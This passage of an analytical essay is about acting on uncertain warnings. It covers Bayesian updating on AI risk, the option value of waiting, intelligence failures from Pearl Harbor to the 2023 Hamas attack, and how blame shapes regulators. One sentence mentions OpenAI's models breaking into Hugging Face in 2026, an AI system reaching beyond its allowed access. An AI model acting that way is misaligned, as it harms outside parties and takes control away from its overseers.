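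The 2% example shows why. Before the rumour, there was about an 11% chance of hearing one, which would raise the credence to 9.3%, and an 89% chance of hearing nothing, which would lower it to 1.1%. The weighted average is 2%, the starting credence. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that further work will leave them 95% sure of a danger. The confirming outcomes alone contribute 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, to today's credence. The remaining outcomes can only add to this, so the official should already be at least 76% confident. If that seems too high to them, they expect confirmation less strongly than they say.

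The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this mistake in a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI. He had noticed that people, including himself, became much more worried about AI each time a better model came out, even when they had expected it. In 2021 he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that if he saw such systems, he would be about 92% sure that things would turn out all right. On reflection he expected to feel much less confident than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

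He thinks this happens because abstract dangers do not feel real. People can accept an argument about future machines and still be shocked when they see such a machine, just as a recruit may know that war is terrible and still be unprepared for a trench. When the later reaction will be better informed, he thinks people should try to adopt some of it in advance. But he does not always trust the later reaction. Someone with a phobia of flying will think a crash is more likely once they are on the plane, but they have no reason to adopt that estimate at home.

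The averaging rule limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Carlsmith applies this to sceptics who put the risk below one in a thousand until it has conventional academic support. If they think there is a 10% chance of a paper in *Nature*, or something equivalent, and such a paper would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. An institution waiting for an official report can check its own estimate in the same way.

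The rule allows predictable changes of mind. Carlsmith imagines a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill everyone aboard, so the risk of death is 8%. After a mile, a sign will appear if there is no waterfall. The passengers should expect, with 80% probability, to see no sign and become more worried. But their estimate of the risk should rise only to 10%, and the 20% chance of complete relief balances that increase. If they jump to 50% when no sign appears, they have either learned something unexpected or were too calm before. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but disaster is unlikely may be in the same position, and can consistently be fairly calm now while expecting to become more worried as the technology arrives.

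Carlsmith warns against taking this too rigidly. People do not have complete sets of probabilities in their heads, and an old estimate may have been wrong. If it was, he thinks it is better to say "oops" and move to the right number than to defend the old one for consistency.

Forecasters can make the check concrete by asking how each possible result would change their beliefs. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If a forecaster accepts both estimates, and means the 0.3% to apply whether or not AI gains those abilities, they can give at most a 20% chance that the abilities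 will exist in the year in question. If they think the abilities are more likely than that, they have to revise at least one of their estimates.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and experts to predict the outcome of a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, and to say how the outcome would affect the risk of a biological disaster. They surveyed the same people again once the result was known. AI helped less than most had expected. The two surveys made it possible to compare how much the result changed respondents' views with how much they had said it would.

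### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

Economists have studied the value of waiting mostly where a decision is hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to avoid irreversible damage now. Suppose that a valley will be worth 60 with a dam. If left alone, it is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, an average of 50. A planner who had to decide now, using these averages, would build the dam. But if the planner can wait to learn the valley's value, there is an equal chance of keeping a valley worth 100 or building a dam worth 60, an average of 80. The difference of 20 is the option value of leaving the valley alone. Waiting is better unless building early brings in more than 20.

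Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later analysed a firm deciding whether to build a factory when it cannot get its money back and the price of its product may rise or fall. The firm, too, may do better to wait, even if the factory would be profitable on average. Fisher showed that the two option values are the same quantity. Both equal the average payoff from making the best choice after learning, minus the highest average payoff from choosing today.

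So the same mathematics can support opposite policies, depending on which step is harder to reverse. A developer cannot recall the weights of a dangerous model after publishing them, so publication resembles the dam. A new licensing system that takes years to set up and is hard to dismantle resembles the factory. The theory applies to both, so an argument that mentions only one is incomplete.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considers both policy costs that society cannot recover and environmental damage that is hard to reverse. In his example, ending a source of pollution costs an unrecoverable $2 billion, and each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. If the damage per ton were certain to stay constant, the policy would be worth adopting whenever that figure was above $16. But the damage per ton may rise or fall unpredictably, and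 moderate uncertainty doubles the threshold to $32. Adopting the policy at once would bring a net gain of about $500 million, but the option to adopt it later is worth about $780 million, so society should wait. The threshold would be lower if the pollution took longer to disperse, because the damage from waiting would be harder to reverse.

An opponent of early AI regulation could reasonably cite this result. However, the damage in Pindyck's example drifts up and down, so the government always has time to respond when it gets worse. The example has no equivalent of h, the chance that a disaster comes first. Pindyck also notes that treating the policy as all or nothing is partly why uncertainty raises the threshold so sharply.

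Expecting to learn more can weaken the case for caution, even where harm accumulates. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares a society that expects better science with one that does not. Both consume something that may prove toxic, and the damage depends on each society's total consumption over time. Better science will let the first society choose more efficiently later, so it will be richer and have less need to make sacrifices now. But its later exposure will also depend on what scientists find, and a society that dislikes this uncertainty will prepare for it by consuming less today.

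Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists call the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier "prudence", and early restraint is justified only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. For one common family of preferences, this requires relative risk aversion to be below 1. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates range from 0.1 to 100. Adding a limit on how quickly society can remove the toxic stock strengthens the case for caution when their condition holds. In one simulation, better information cuts early consumption from 10 to 4 without the limit and to below 2 with it. A different constraint, under which society cannot relax its controls once imposed, can reverse the conclusion.

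AI complicates the decision to wait because people learn about it partly by building and using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. Scaling up teaches it more but cannot be undone, while waiting is safer but delays the benefits. The company also cares less than society does about the harms, or gains more from success. The regulator best protects against the worst case by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The company may go slower than the cap if it privately learns something alarming. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also finds that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time.

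Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is a good one, since a pause would have prevented some of that learning. The first is weaker, because someone who thought the risk was 10% or 20% would also have expected that harm probably wouldn't occur, and could still have been right to want a pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo were also writing in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

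### Believing now and acting later

An institution should update its credence as soon as a signal arrives. Whether to act is a separate decision, which also depends on costs and timing. The table uses the earlier 2% prior and two independent rumours, with a cost of 10 and a perfect test on the way. It shows the highest chance of an early strike at which waiting is still better.

| Credence | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
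|---|---|---|
| 2% (no rumour) | any | 49% |
| 9% (one rumour) | any | 10% |
| 34% (two rumours) | 22% | 2% |

When the loss is 100, the first rumour changes no decision, so an institution that carries on as before may still have taken it seriously. When the loss is 1,000, the same rumour cuts the tolerable risk of waiting from 49% to 10%. Officials who refuse to revise their credence until the test results arrive will keep using 49%, and may wait months longer than they should. Their mistake is failing to update on the rumour, although outsiders see only that they haven't acted.

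Waiting is an error, then, when a real danger is too likely to strike first, or when no result that could arrive in time would change the decision. It is also an error when nobody is producing the evidence. Officials who say that they need more proof should be able to name the test, the people running it and the date they expect an answer. (An agency may also have to wait because the law demands more proof than the arithmetic does, but that is a constraint on the agency and tells nobody how likely the danger is.)

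C in these formulas is the cost of a particular measure, so waiting can be rational for one measure but not for another. At a credence of 9%, a bank might sensibly postpone an emergency replacement of all its encryption, but it should not postpone listing where it uses RSA, which costs little. Since the bank would have to replace RSA eventually anyway, the true cost of starting early was only the extra expense of doing the work sooner. Using that much smaller figure for C, instead of the full price of the migration, makes the break-even point much lower.

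## Why intelligence warnings go unheeded

Intelligence agencies have dealt with unconfirmed warnings for much longer than AI regulators have. When a commission or historian goes through the files after a surprise attack, they usually find warnings. Scholars have argued since the 1960s about why nobody acted on them.

### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii. American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages, and Washington could usually predict what Japan's diplomats would do. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) set out to explain why the United States was so unprepared despite having so many warnings.

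She answered that the true signals were hard to pick out of the noise, meaning all the other information that was irrelevant or misleading. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where in the harbour each warship lay. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, so American analysts could take the request for routine spying, though in hindsight it looks like preparation for a bombing raid. In late November Washington told its Pacific commanders to expect war, and the navy's message listed likely targets in the Philippines and South-East Asia. The army commander in Hawaii took the danger of war seriously but was worried about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb.

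People who know how a story ended find it hard to recover this uncertainty. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings and gave one group no ending. People who had been told an ending thought it had been more likely than those told none did, and they did not notice that knowing it had influenced them. This is hindsight bias, and anyone who judges a missed warning is prone to it. For example, the Honolulu request seems to have a high likelihood ratio if one forgets the other ports.

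Apart from noise, warnings can go unheeded because people wait to be certain. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling lists among the causes of surprise people's inability to "rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later study of Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst as choosing between alerting the leader now and waiting to learn more. The right choice depends on how fast the crisis is moving and what the leader would want. An analyst who has said nothing may therefore have seen the danger and decided to wait.

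### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli officers had watched both armies gather at the front for days. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), put most of the blame on military intelligence and its attachment to what Israelis called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Analysts who believed this explained away the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as another exercise. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, American analysts considered that the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, might start a war he knew he would lose, but they too judged that he would not.

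The commission's second finding was that the army had based its defence plans on a promise of warning that intelligence had no grounds to make. Israel relied on reservists, who needed time to reach the front. The director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had assured the army that he could always give enough notice of a full-scale war for an orderly call-up. The army had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. In effect, it had arranged to wait for confirmation without checking that confirmation would come in time.

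Evidence of an attack may not improve as the attack approaches, because an attacker can keep the plan from almost everyone until the end. Grabo's *Strategic Warning*, an article in a CIA journal, describes the expectation that it will improve as widely held. Of 281 Egyptian officers whom Israel captured and questioned after the Yom Kippur attack, only 18 had known two days beforehand that it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur*, so eavesdropping on the other 263 at that point would not have revealed the plan.

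Israel's best eavesdropping equipment was off in any case. The prime minister, Golda Meir, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, were certain that secret listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means", would alert them to any Arab move. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph writes in The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal* that one device had fallen into Egyptian hands a few months earlier. Officials then limited the use of the others and gave Zeira sole authority to activate them. He ignored pleas to do so, according to testimony declassified decades later and reported in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*, and may have misled Dayan about it. A device that is off is silent whether or not an attack is coming, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. Meir and Dayan thought the devices were working,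 so the silence reassured them.

On the eve of the war, Zeira told his colleagues that the likelihood of an attack was "low and even lower than low", according to Ynetnews. The army's chief of staff, David Elazar, still put the regular army on high alert that Friday and reinforced the front lines. Shmuel Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, sees this as sensible risk management, given that Elazar's intelligence chief thought war very unlikely. These measures were far from enough, partly because Elazar and Dayan overestimated how well the regular army could hold out until the reserves arrived. Even if they were right to think war improbable, they may have misjudged how much they stood to lose.

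The commission thought Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week, and an extensive one by Friday morning at the latest, even though the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This view fits the break-even rule, since a small chance of invasion can justify an expensive precaution. *Interlude Complacent Alert* also describes a fear that total mobilisation would lead to escalation, a risk that looked less worth taking because war was thought unlikely.

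At about 4:30 on Saturday morning, Zeira reported that war would begin at 18:00. Meir chose to mobilise the reserves in full, but she and Dayan rejected Elazar's proposal for a pre-emptive air strike because of the diplomatic risk. The attack came at about 14:00. The leaders had acted within a few hours of getting confirmation, but preparing for the attack required several days.

### Whether false alarms dulled the response

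A popular explanation is that Israel had heard such warnings too often. In December 1972 Meir called a consultation after reports that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of the month, according to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. More reports in the spring pointed to an attack in May. In the usual telling, Elazar and Dayan prepared the army for war at great expense, while Zeira doubted that war was coming and was right. The political scientist Richard Betts supports this account in a note to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He writes that Elazar lost credibility after being wrong in May and complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. But Betts's evidence was a personal communication from another scholar, which is weak support for such a famous lesson.

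In *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, Gelber (2013) disputes the story using the minutes of government and general staff meetings. He argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring, that they were preparing for the medium and long term, and that they called up reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If he is right, May was not much of a false alarm and cannot have done much to dull the response in October.

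According to Gelber, the conception's own condition for an Egyptian attack was met in April, when Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt. The government then directed the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, but the army ignored the directive when the time came. The analysts had a clear idea of what would make war possible and noticed when it happened, but a few months later they were again explaining why Egypt would not attack.

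A case from 2023 gives better evidence that a false alarm can do harm. On 7 October, Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel. *Bringing Politics Back In* (Stein, 2024) reports that in late September some Israeli officers had thought a limited attack so likely that they recommended striking first. The army's leaders refused, but they sent more infantry to the border and alerted the air force. No attack came, and commanders in the south grew more confident that Hamas was afraid to fight. In the early hours of 7 October, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas had activated hundreds of phones with Israeli SIM cards. Officials called this "a weak signal" because earlier activations had led to nothing. They sent a few special teams south but did not reinforce the border as they had in September.

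Officials are right to discount a signal somewhat after false alarms. If a signal always appears before an attack and also on one ordinary night in fifty, its likelihood ratio is 50. If it turns out to appear on one ordinary night in ten, the ratio is only 10. A signal with a ratio of 10 still matters, though, and moving troops for a night is a small burden compared with losing a border. The officials could reasonably call the signal weak, but that did not by itself justify leaving the border as it was.

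An enemy can also produce false alarms on purpose. According to Stein, Hamas fighters openly and repeatedly approached the border fence during 2023 so that the soldiers watching it would get used to them.

Some alarms that look false were probably real. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict a war and the attacker calls it off because surprise is lost, the analysts appear to have been wrong. One Israeli officer thought that the September deployment had made Hamas's leader decide to wait. His colleagues took the quiet as evidence that Hamas was deterred in general, but it could just as well have meant that Hamas was deterred only while the extra troops were there.

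### Iraq and the opposite error

Leaders can also believe warnings too readily, as American and British leaders did in 2003, with terrible results. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. President George W. Bush argued that month that the country "cannot wait for the final proof", which might come as a mushroom cloud. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

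An earlier miss helped cause this false alarm. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than Western agencies had thought, and analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again. When they could not find weapons in 2002, many concluded that Iraq was hiding them well. Like the Israelis, who had taken preparations for war as evidence of an exercise, the Americans interpreted the evidence to fit a strong prior belief.

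Bush's argument about final proof had some merit, and people make the same argument for acting early on AI, but it fit this case poorly. An invasion was enormously expensive and impossible to undo, and a reasonable test was already under way. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and had found no stockpiles. Their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in March 2003 that the main remaining tasks would take months. Supporters of the war replied that Iraq would use the time to stall, and that an army could not stay in the desert indefinitely. Even so, the chance of an Iraqi attack during those months was low, and the case for waiting was strong by the arithmetic of the previous section.

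A lower evidence threshold would have made Israel safer in 1973 but would have made the mistake over Iraq more likely. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports of planned attacks, of which 10 are real, and ranks them by strength. If it responds only to the strongest 20, it might catch 5 real attacks and raise 15 false alarms. If it responds to the strongest 200, it might catch 9 and raise 191, which is four more attacks caught and 176 more false alarms. The extra false alarms are well worth accepting if the response is a phone call to a border post, but no country could sustain them if the response were a general mobilisation.

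### Words and numbers

Leaders cannot tell whether a warning meets their threshold for acting unless they know how likely the analysts think the danger is. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered that he personally put the chance at about 65%. The official was shaken, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

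Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had spent weeks agreeing on the wording but had understood it differently. For a policymaker with a break-even point of 50%, some members' answers supported acting and others' did not.

Kent proposed a scale in which "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. "Probably not" would mean about 30%, and "almost certainly not" about 7%, give or take 5. He wanted to keep "possible" for dangers whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. He admitted that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway, and he never got the scale printed in the official estimates.

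Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. Kent also noticed that a reader who sees the word "improbable" will probably stop worrying, even though a 30% chance of something important is highly significant. Zeira's "lower than low" is an extreme case. Even on Kent's scale, "almost certainly not" leaves a chance of between 2% and 12%, which may be enough to justify calling up some reservists.

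Kent also thought writers chose vague expressions partly to avoid responsibility for a definite judgment. Officials in 2026 may have had better reasons to be vague when they said the cryptographic weaknesses posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but their readers had the same difficulty as the planning staff in 1951.

### Ukraine and the warning without sources

The day before the 1973 war, an Egyptian source for Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, suggested that Israel publish the Arab attack plans to deter the attack. Nobody took up the idea, according to Gross's *'Odds of war lower than low'*. The United States tried something similar before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. From late 2021, American officials said publicly that Russia was preparing a large offensive and described its plans in unusual detail.

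Many people did not believe the US warnings that Russia was preparing to attack Ukraine. On 3 February 2022, State Department spokesman Ned Price announced that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. When a reporter asked for evidence, Price replied in effect that his statement was the evidence, since officials had declassified it for release. He could not show more without exposing how the United States knew. The reporter, like many other sceptics, brought up the false US intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

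People who cannot see the sources behind a warning have to judge it by the record of those giving it. After the 2003 Iraq war, a reasonable person could think that American officials would quite often make such a warning even if it were untrue. This made their later, accurate warning that Russia would invade Ukraine weaker evidence. Commercial satellite photographs let outsiders confirm the presence of Russian troops, but could not show whether President Vladimir Putin would order them to cross the border.

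Some allied governments saw the same troops as the Americans but doubted that Putin would invade. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that the Americans had been right, and that French analysts had expected the "monstrous" cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. Like the Israelis in 1973, they had relied on a theory of what a sensible enemy would do. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January 2022 that the warnings were causing panic and damaging the economy. He later said that preparing the public openly for an invasion would have cost the country $7 billion a month, money it would have lost even if the Russians had gone home.

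Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The public warnings did not deter the invasion, but they probably helped the allies prepare sanctions and made Russian pretexts less convincing. According to National Intelligence University (2024), one of the basic functions of warning is to communicate persuasively with those who have the power to act. Persuasion is much harder when the evidence has to stay secret. The US National Security Agency had the same problem in December 2026, when it told network operators to hurry without naming any weak algorithm.

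### Whether such failures are inevitable

Betts thinks nobody can prevent intelligence failures by reorganising the agencies, because the evidence is ambiguous, leaders have mixed feelings about what to do, and reforms decay as people forget the disaster that prompted them. He argues that leaders' psychology causes more major failures than analysts failing to find the relevant facts, since leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. The usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always assuming the worst, either take more time than leaders have or cause new problems.

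One of his examples shows how a remedy for one failure can cause another. A US Senate committee criticised decision makers for following the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis, a habit that had contributed to an intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. In October 1973 people had made the opposite mistake, disregarding raw reports of war preparations because analysts had concluded that war was unlikely. A rule to trust raw reports, or to trust finished analysis, would have prevented only one of these failures.

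Israel's later history partly supports Betts. After 1973, military intelligence set up a special unit to challenge the prevailing view, and it still existed when Hamas attacked in 2023. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*, traces commissions from 1963 to 2007 that recommended changes, mainly to give the government sources of analysis other than the army. Most of the changes never took hold, which Roll blames on inertia, resistance from military intelligence and politicians' lack of interest. This looks like the decay Betts predicted, but reforms that nobody fully carried out cannot show that reform is useless. Since 2023, some Israeli military thinkers have concluded that surprise is essentially inevitable. Roll considers it premature to give up on strategic intelligence and thinks the difficulty of warning makes it more urgent to improve the institutions.

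The political scientist Erik Dahl is more hopeful. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, he argues that defenders succeed when they have tactical intelligence about a particular attack and leaders who are willing to listen. At Pearl Harbor, he argues, they had neither. General warnings, in his account, are common and rarely lead anyone to act. He therefore rejects the view that attacks succeed because important warnings get lost in noise. Wohlstetter thought the relevant clues to Pearl Harbor had been there, whereas Dahl thinks the most useful ones were missing.

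His contrasting case is the Battle of Midway, six months later. American codebreakers believed that "AF", the Japanese code name for the next target, meant Midway, but some officers in Washington doubted it. So the codebreakers had the Midway garrison report in an uncoded radio message that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards they read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. The American commander, Chester Nimitz, moved his aircraft carriers into position and won. The codebreakers had found an easy way to settle the question before the attack, and Nimitz was ready to act on the answer.

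Dahl's two conditions are harder to apply in advance. Specific intelligence tends to arrive late, and some responses are slow. Israel got a specific warning in 1973 and its prime minister listened, but the warning came less than ten hours before the attack and a full mobilisation took days. The conditions also risk being circular, because a leader who acts on a warning will always look receptive afterwards.

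Stein suggests that leaders' political priorities can help predict whether they will heed a warning. In the summer of 2023, Israeli intelligence chiefs warned that deep domestic divisions over the government's agenda made Israel look weak to its enemies, who might attack. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, discounted this and made it known that he expected detailed information to support any future warning of war. He asked for no such detail from those who told him that Hamas was deterred, although there was very little direct evidence of what Hamas intended. A quiet Gaza suited his government, which wanted to concentrate on the West Bank. Stein acknowledges that the leaders of 1973 were surprised even though they repeatedly challenged their intelligence estimates, so open-minded leadership alone does not prevent surprise.

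Confidence that Hamas was deterred also led Israel to collect less evidence. Military intelligence did less to find out what Hamas's battalion and brigade commanders intended, and left only three junior staff in the department that was supposed to warn of an invasion. Soldiers watching the border reported that Hamas was rehearsing an attack plan Israel had obtained in 2022, but senior officers dismissed their reports. An agency that stops looking for a danger will find less evidence of it, and may then take the lack of evidence as a sign that it was right to stop.

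### The missing successes

Nearly all the cases in this literature are disasters, so it is hard to judge how badly agencies perform. *Early Warning Revisited* notes that scholars focused for decades on failures to detect surprise attacks. Successes attract less attention. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2008), discussing a later book by Betts, points out that most people would not have noticed if the police had arrested the leader of the 11 September hijackers a few months before the attacks. An episode of the US Army War College's podcast War Room, featuring Betts, describes thwarted attacks as far more numerous than successful ones.

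Studying only disasters also makes warnings look more reliable than they are. A researcher who finds warnings before every surprise attack still doesn't know how often similar warnings appeared in years without one. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worriers came to him with awful predictions of war, and every year he told them there would be none. "I was only wrong twice," he said. By a simple count of correct forecasts his record was superb, but the two he got wrong were the world wars.

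## How blame and the behaviour of others delay action

An official who believes a warning may still have personal reasons to wait. If they order a costly precaution and no danger appears, everyone will know who ordered it, and the official may look foolish. The same can happen if the danger was real and the precaution worked, because people see no harm in that case either. Programmers spent years repairing computers for the year 2000 and few systems failed, so people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated.

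A variant of the break-even rule shows how much it can matter whether the public can tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm. Suppose an official loses 3 units of reputation for a false alarm and 4 for a miss. If the public can always tell the difference, the official loses reputation by acting only when the danger was not real, so acting is better for their reputation if they think the danger is more than 3/7 (43%) likely to be real. If the public can never tell, the official loses 3 units every time they act, and the break-even point rises to 75%. If the public can never tell and a false alarm also damages the official's reputation more than a miss, perhaps because everyone else missed the danger too, the official does better to wait even when certain the danger is real. The public's loss affects this calculation only if worse disasters bring more blame.

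### What voters reward

The best evidence that elected officials face such incentives comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending in about 3,000 US counties with results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and planning for earthquakes. They tested whether the president's party gained votes in counties that had received more of either in the three years before an election. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result.

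Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the president's party, and each extra vote corresponded to about $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The first estimate is uncertain, with a range of about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

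It is less clear why voters behaved like this. Healy and Malhotra suggest that people cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation, but they could not test this directly. They found that relief spending won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it went towards clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending also goes on shared goods, such as levees, so voters may ignore it because they do not receive the money themselves, rather than because they cannot see the damage it prevented.

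Other researchers think voters care more about prevention than this. The 2035 Initiative's brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically underestimate public support for preparedness. But a legislator who wrongly expects no reward for preparedness will still neglect it.

A vivid disaster can reverse the incentive for a while. In January 2005, experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Concern faded even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named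 flood protection as their top concern, though the two surveys asked slightly different questions.

Applying these findings to AI is an extrapolation, because there is no long run of AI disasters and elections to compare, only anecdotes. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. Some researchers accused the company of hype, and it released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2026 economists were still calling the 2023 letter that asked for a pause premature. So people do remember who raised an AI alarm, but the mockery over GPT-2 did not stop Anthropic, whose chief executive had helped build that model, from holding back Mythos in 2026.

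### Why a drug regulator demands strong proof

Blame can also make an agency stricter. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, journalists can find and name the victims. If it delays a good one, people die of a disease they already had, and hardly anyone connects their deaths with the agency. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, calls these deaths the "invisible graveyard". An official who fears blame will therefore ask for more proof before approving a drug.

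In both cases officials are safer doing nothing, but the public gets opposite results. The levee goes unbuilt, and the dangerous drug stays off the market. An AI regulator that has to intervene against models already on sale is in the position of the levee builder, and fear of blame will probably make it slow to restrict them. If companies needed a licence for each model, the same fear would probably make it slow to let them sell. (Nobody has measured either effect for AI.)

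A trial can mislead the FDA by making a useless drug look effective or an effective drug look useless. By convention, a useless drug should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. A stricter limit would keep out more useless drugs, but it would also reject more effective ones unless the trial enrolled more patients.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would do patients the least harm. They used data on the burden of each disease in the United States to decide how heavily to weigh each error. They assumed that a useless drug has side effects, so approving one hurts patients, while rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. They also counted the harm to people who received ineffective treatment during the trial, then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the least expected harm overall.

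For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no effective treatment, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the convention. Patients with so little time lose much less by trying a useless drug than by missing a good one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the convention was too lax. In an earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), the best limit was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

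These figures depend on how one weighs a side effect against a death, and on how likely a new drug is to work. They also do not show that blame is the cause. FEE and the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, cite the calculation in arguing that fear of blame makes the FDA too cautious. But blame alone should make the agency too strict about every disease, and it was not strict enough about prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the usual limits to quality control in manufacturing, which suggests the simpler explanation that the FDA uses a borrowed convention that is the same however deadly the disease is. An AI regulator that demanded the same strength of evidence for every risk would make the same mistake.

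### Reading danger from other people's calm

People also look at one another to decide whether a danger is real. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. In another version three students sat together, and in five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it became thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, about 98% of the groups would have done so. In a third version two of the three people were actors who pretended not to care, and only one of the ten real subjects reported the smoke. Although ten is a small sample, the difference from the students who were alone is too large to put down to chance.

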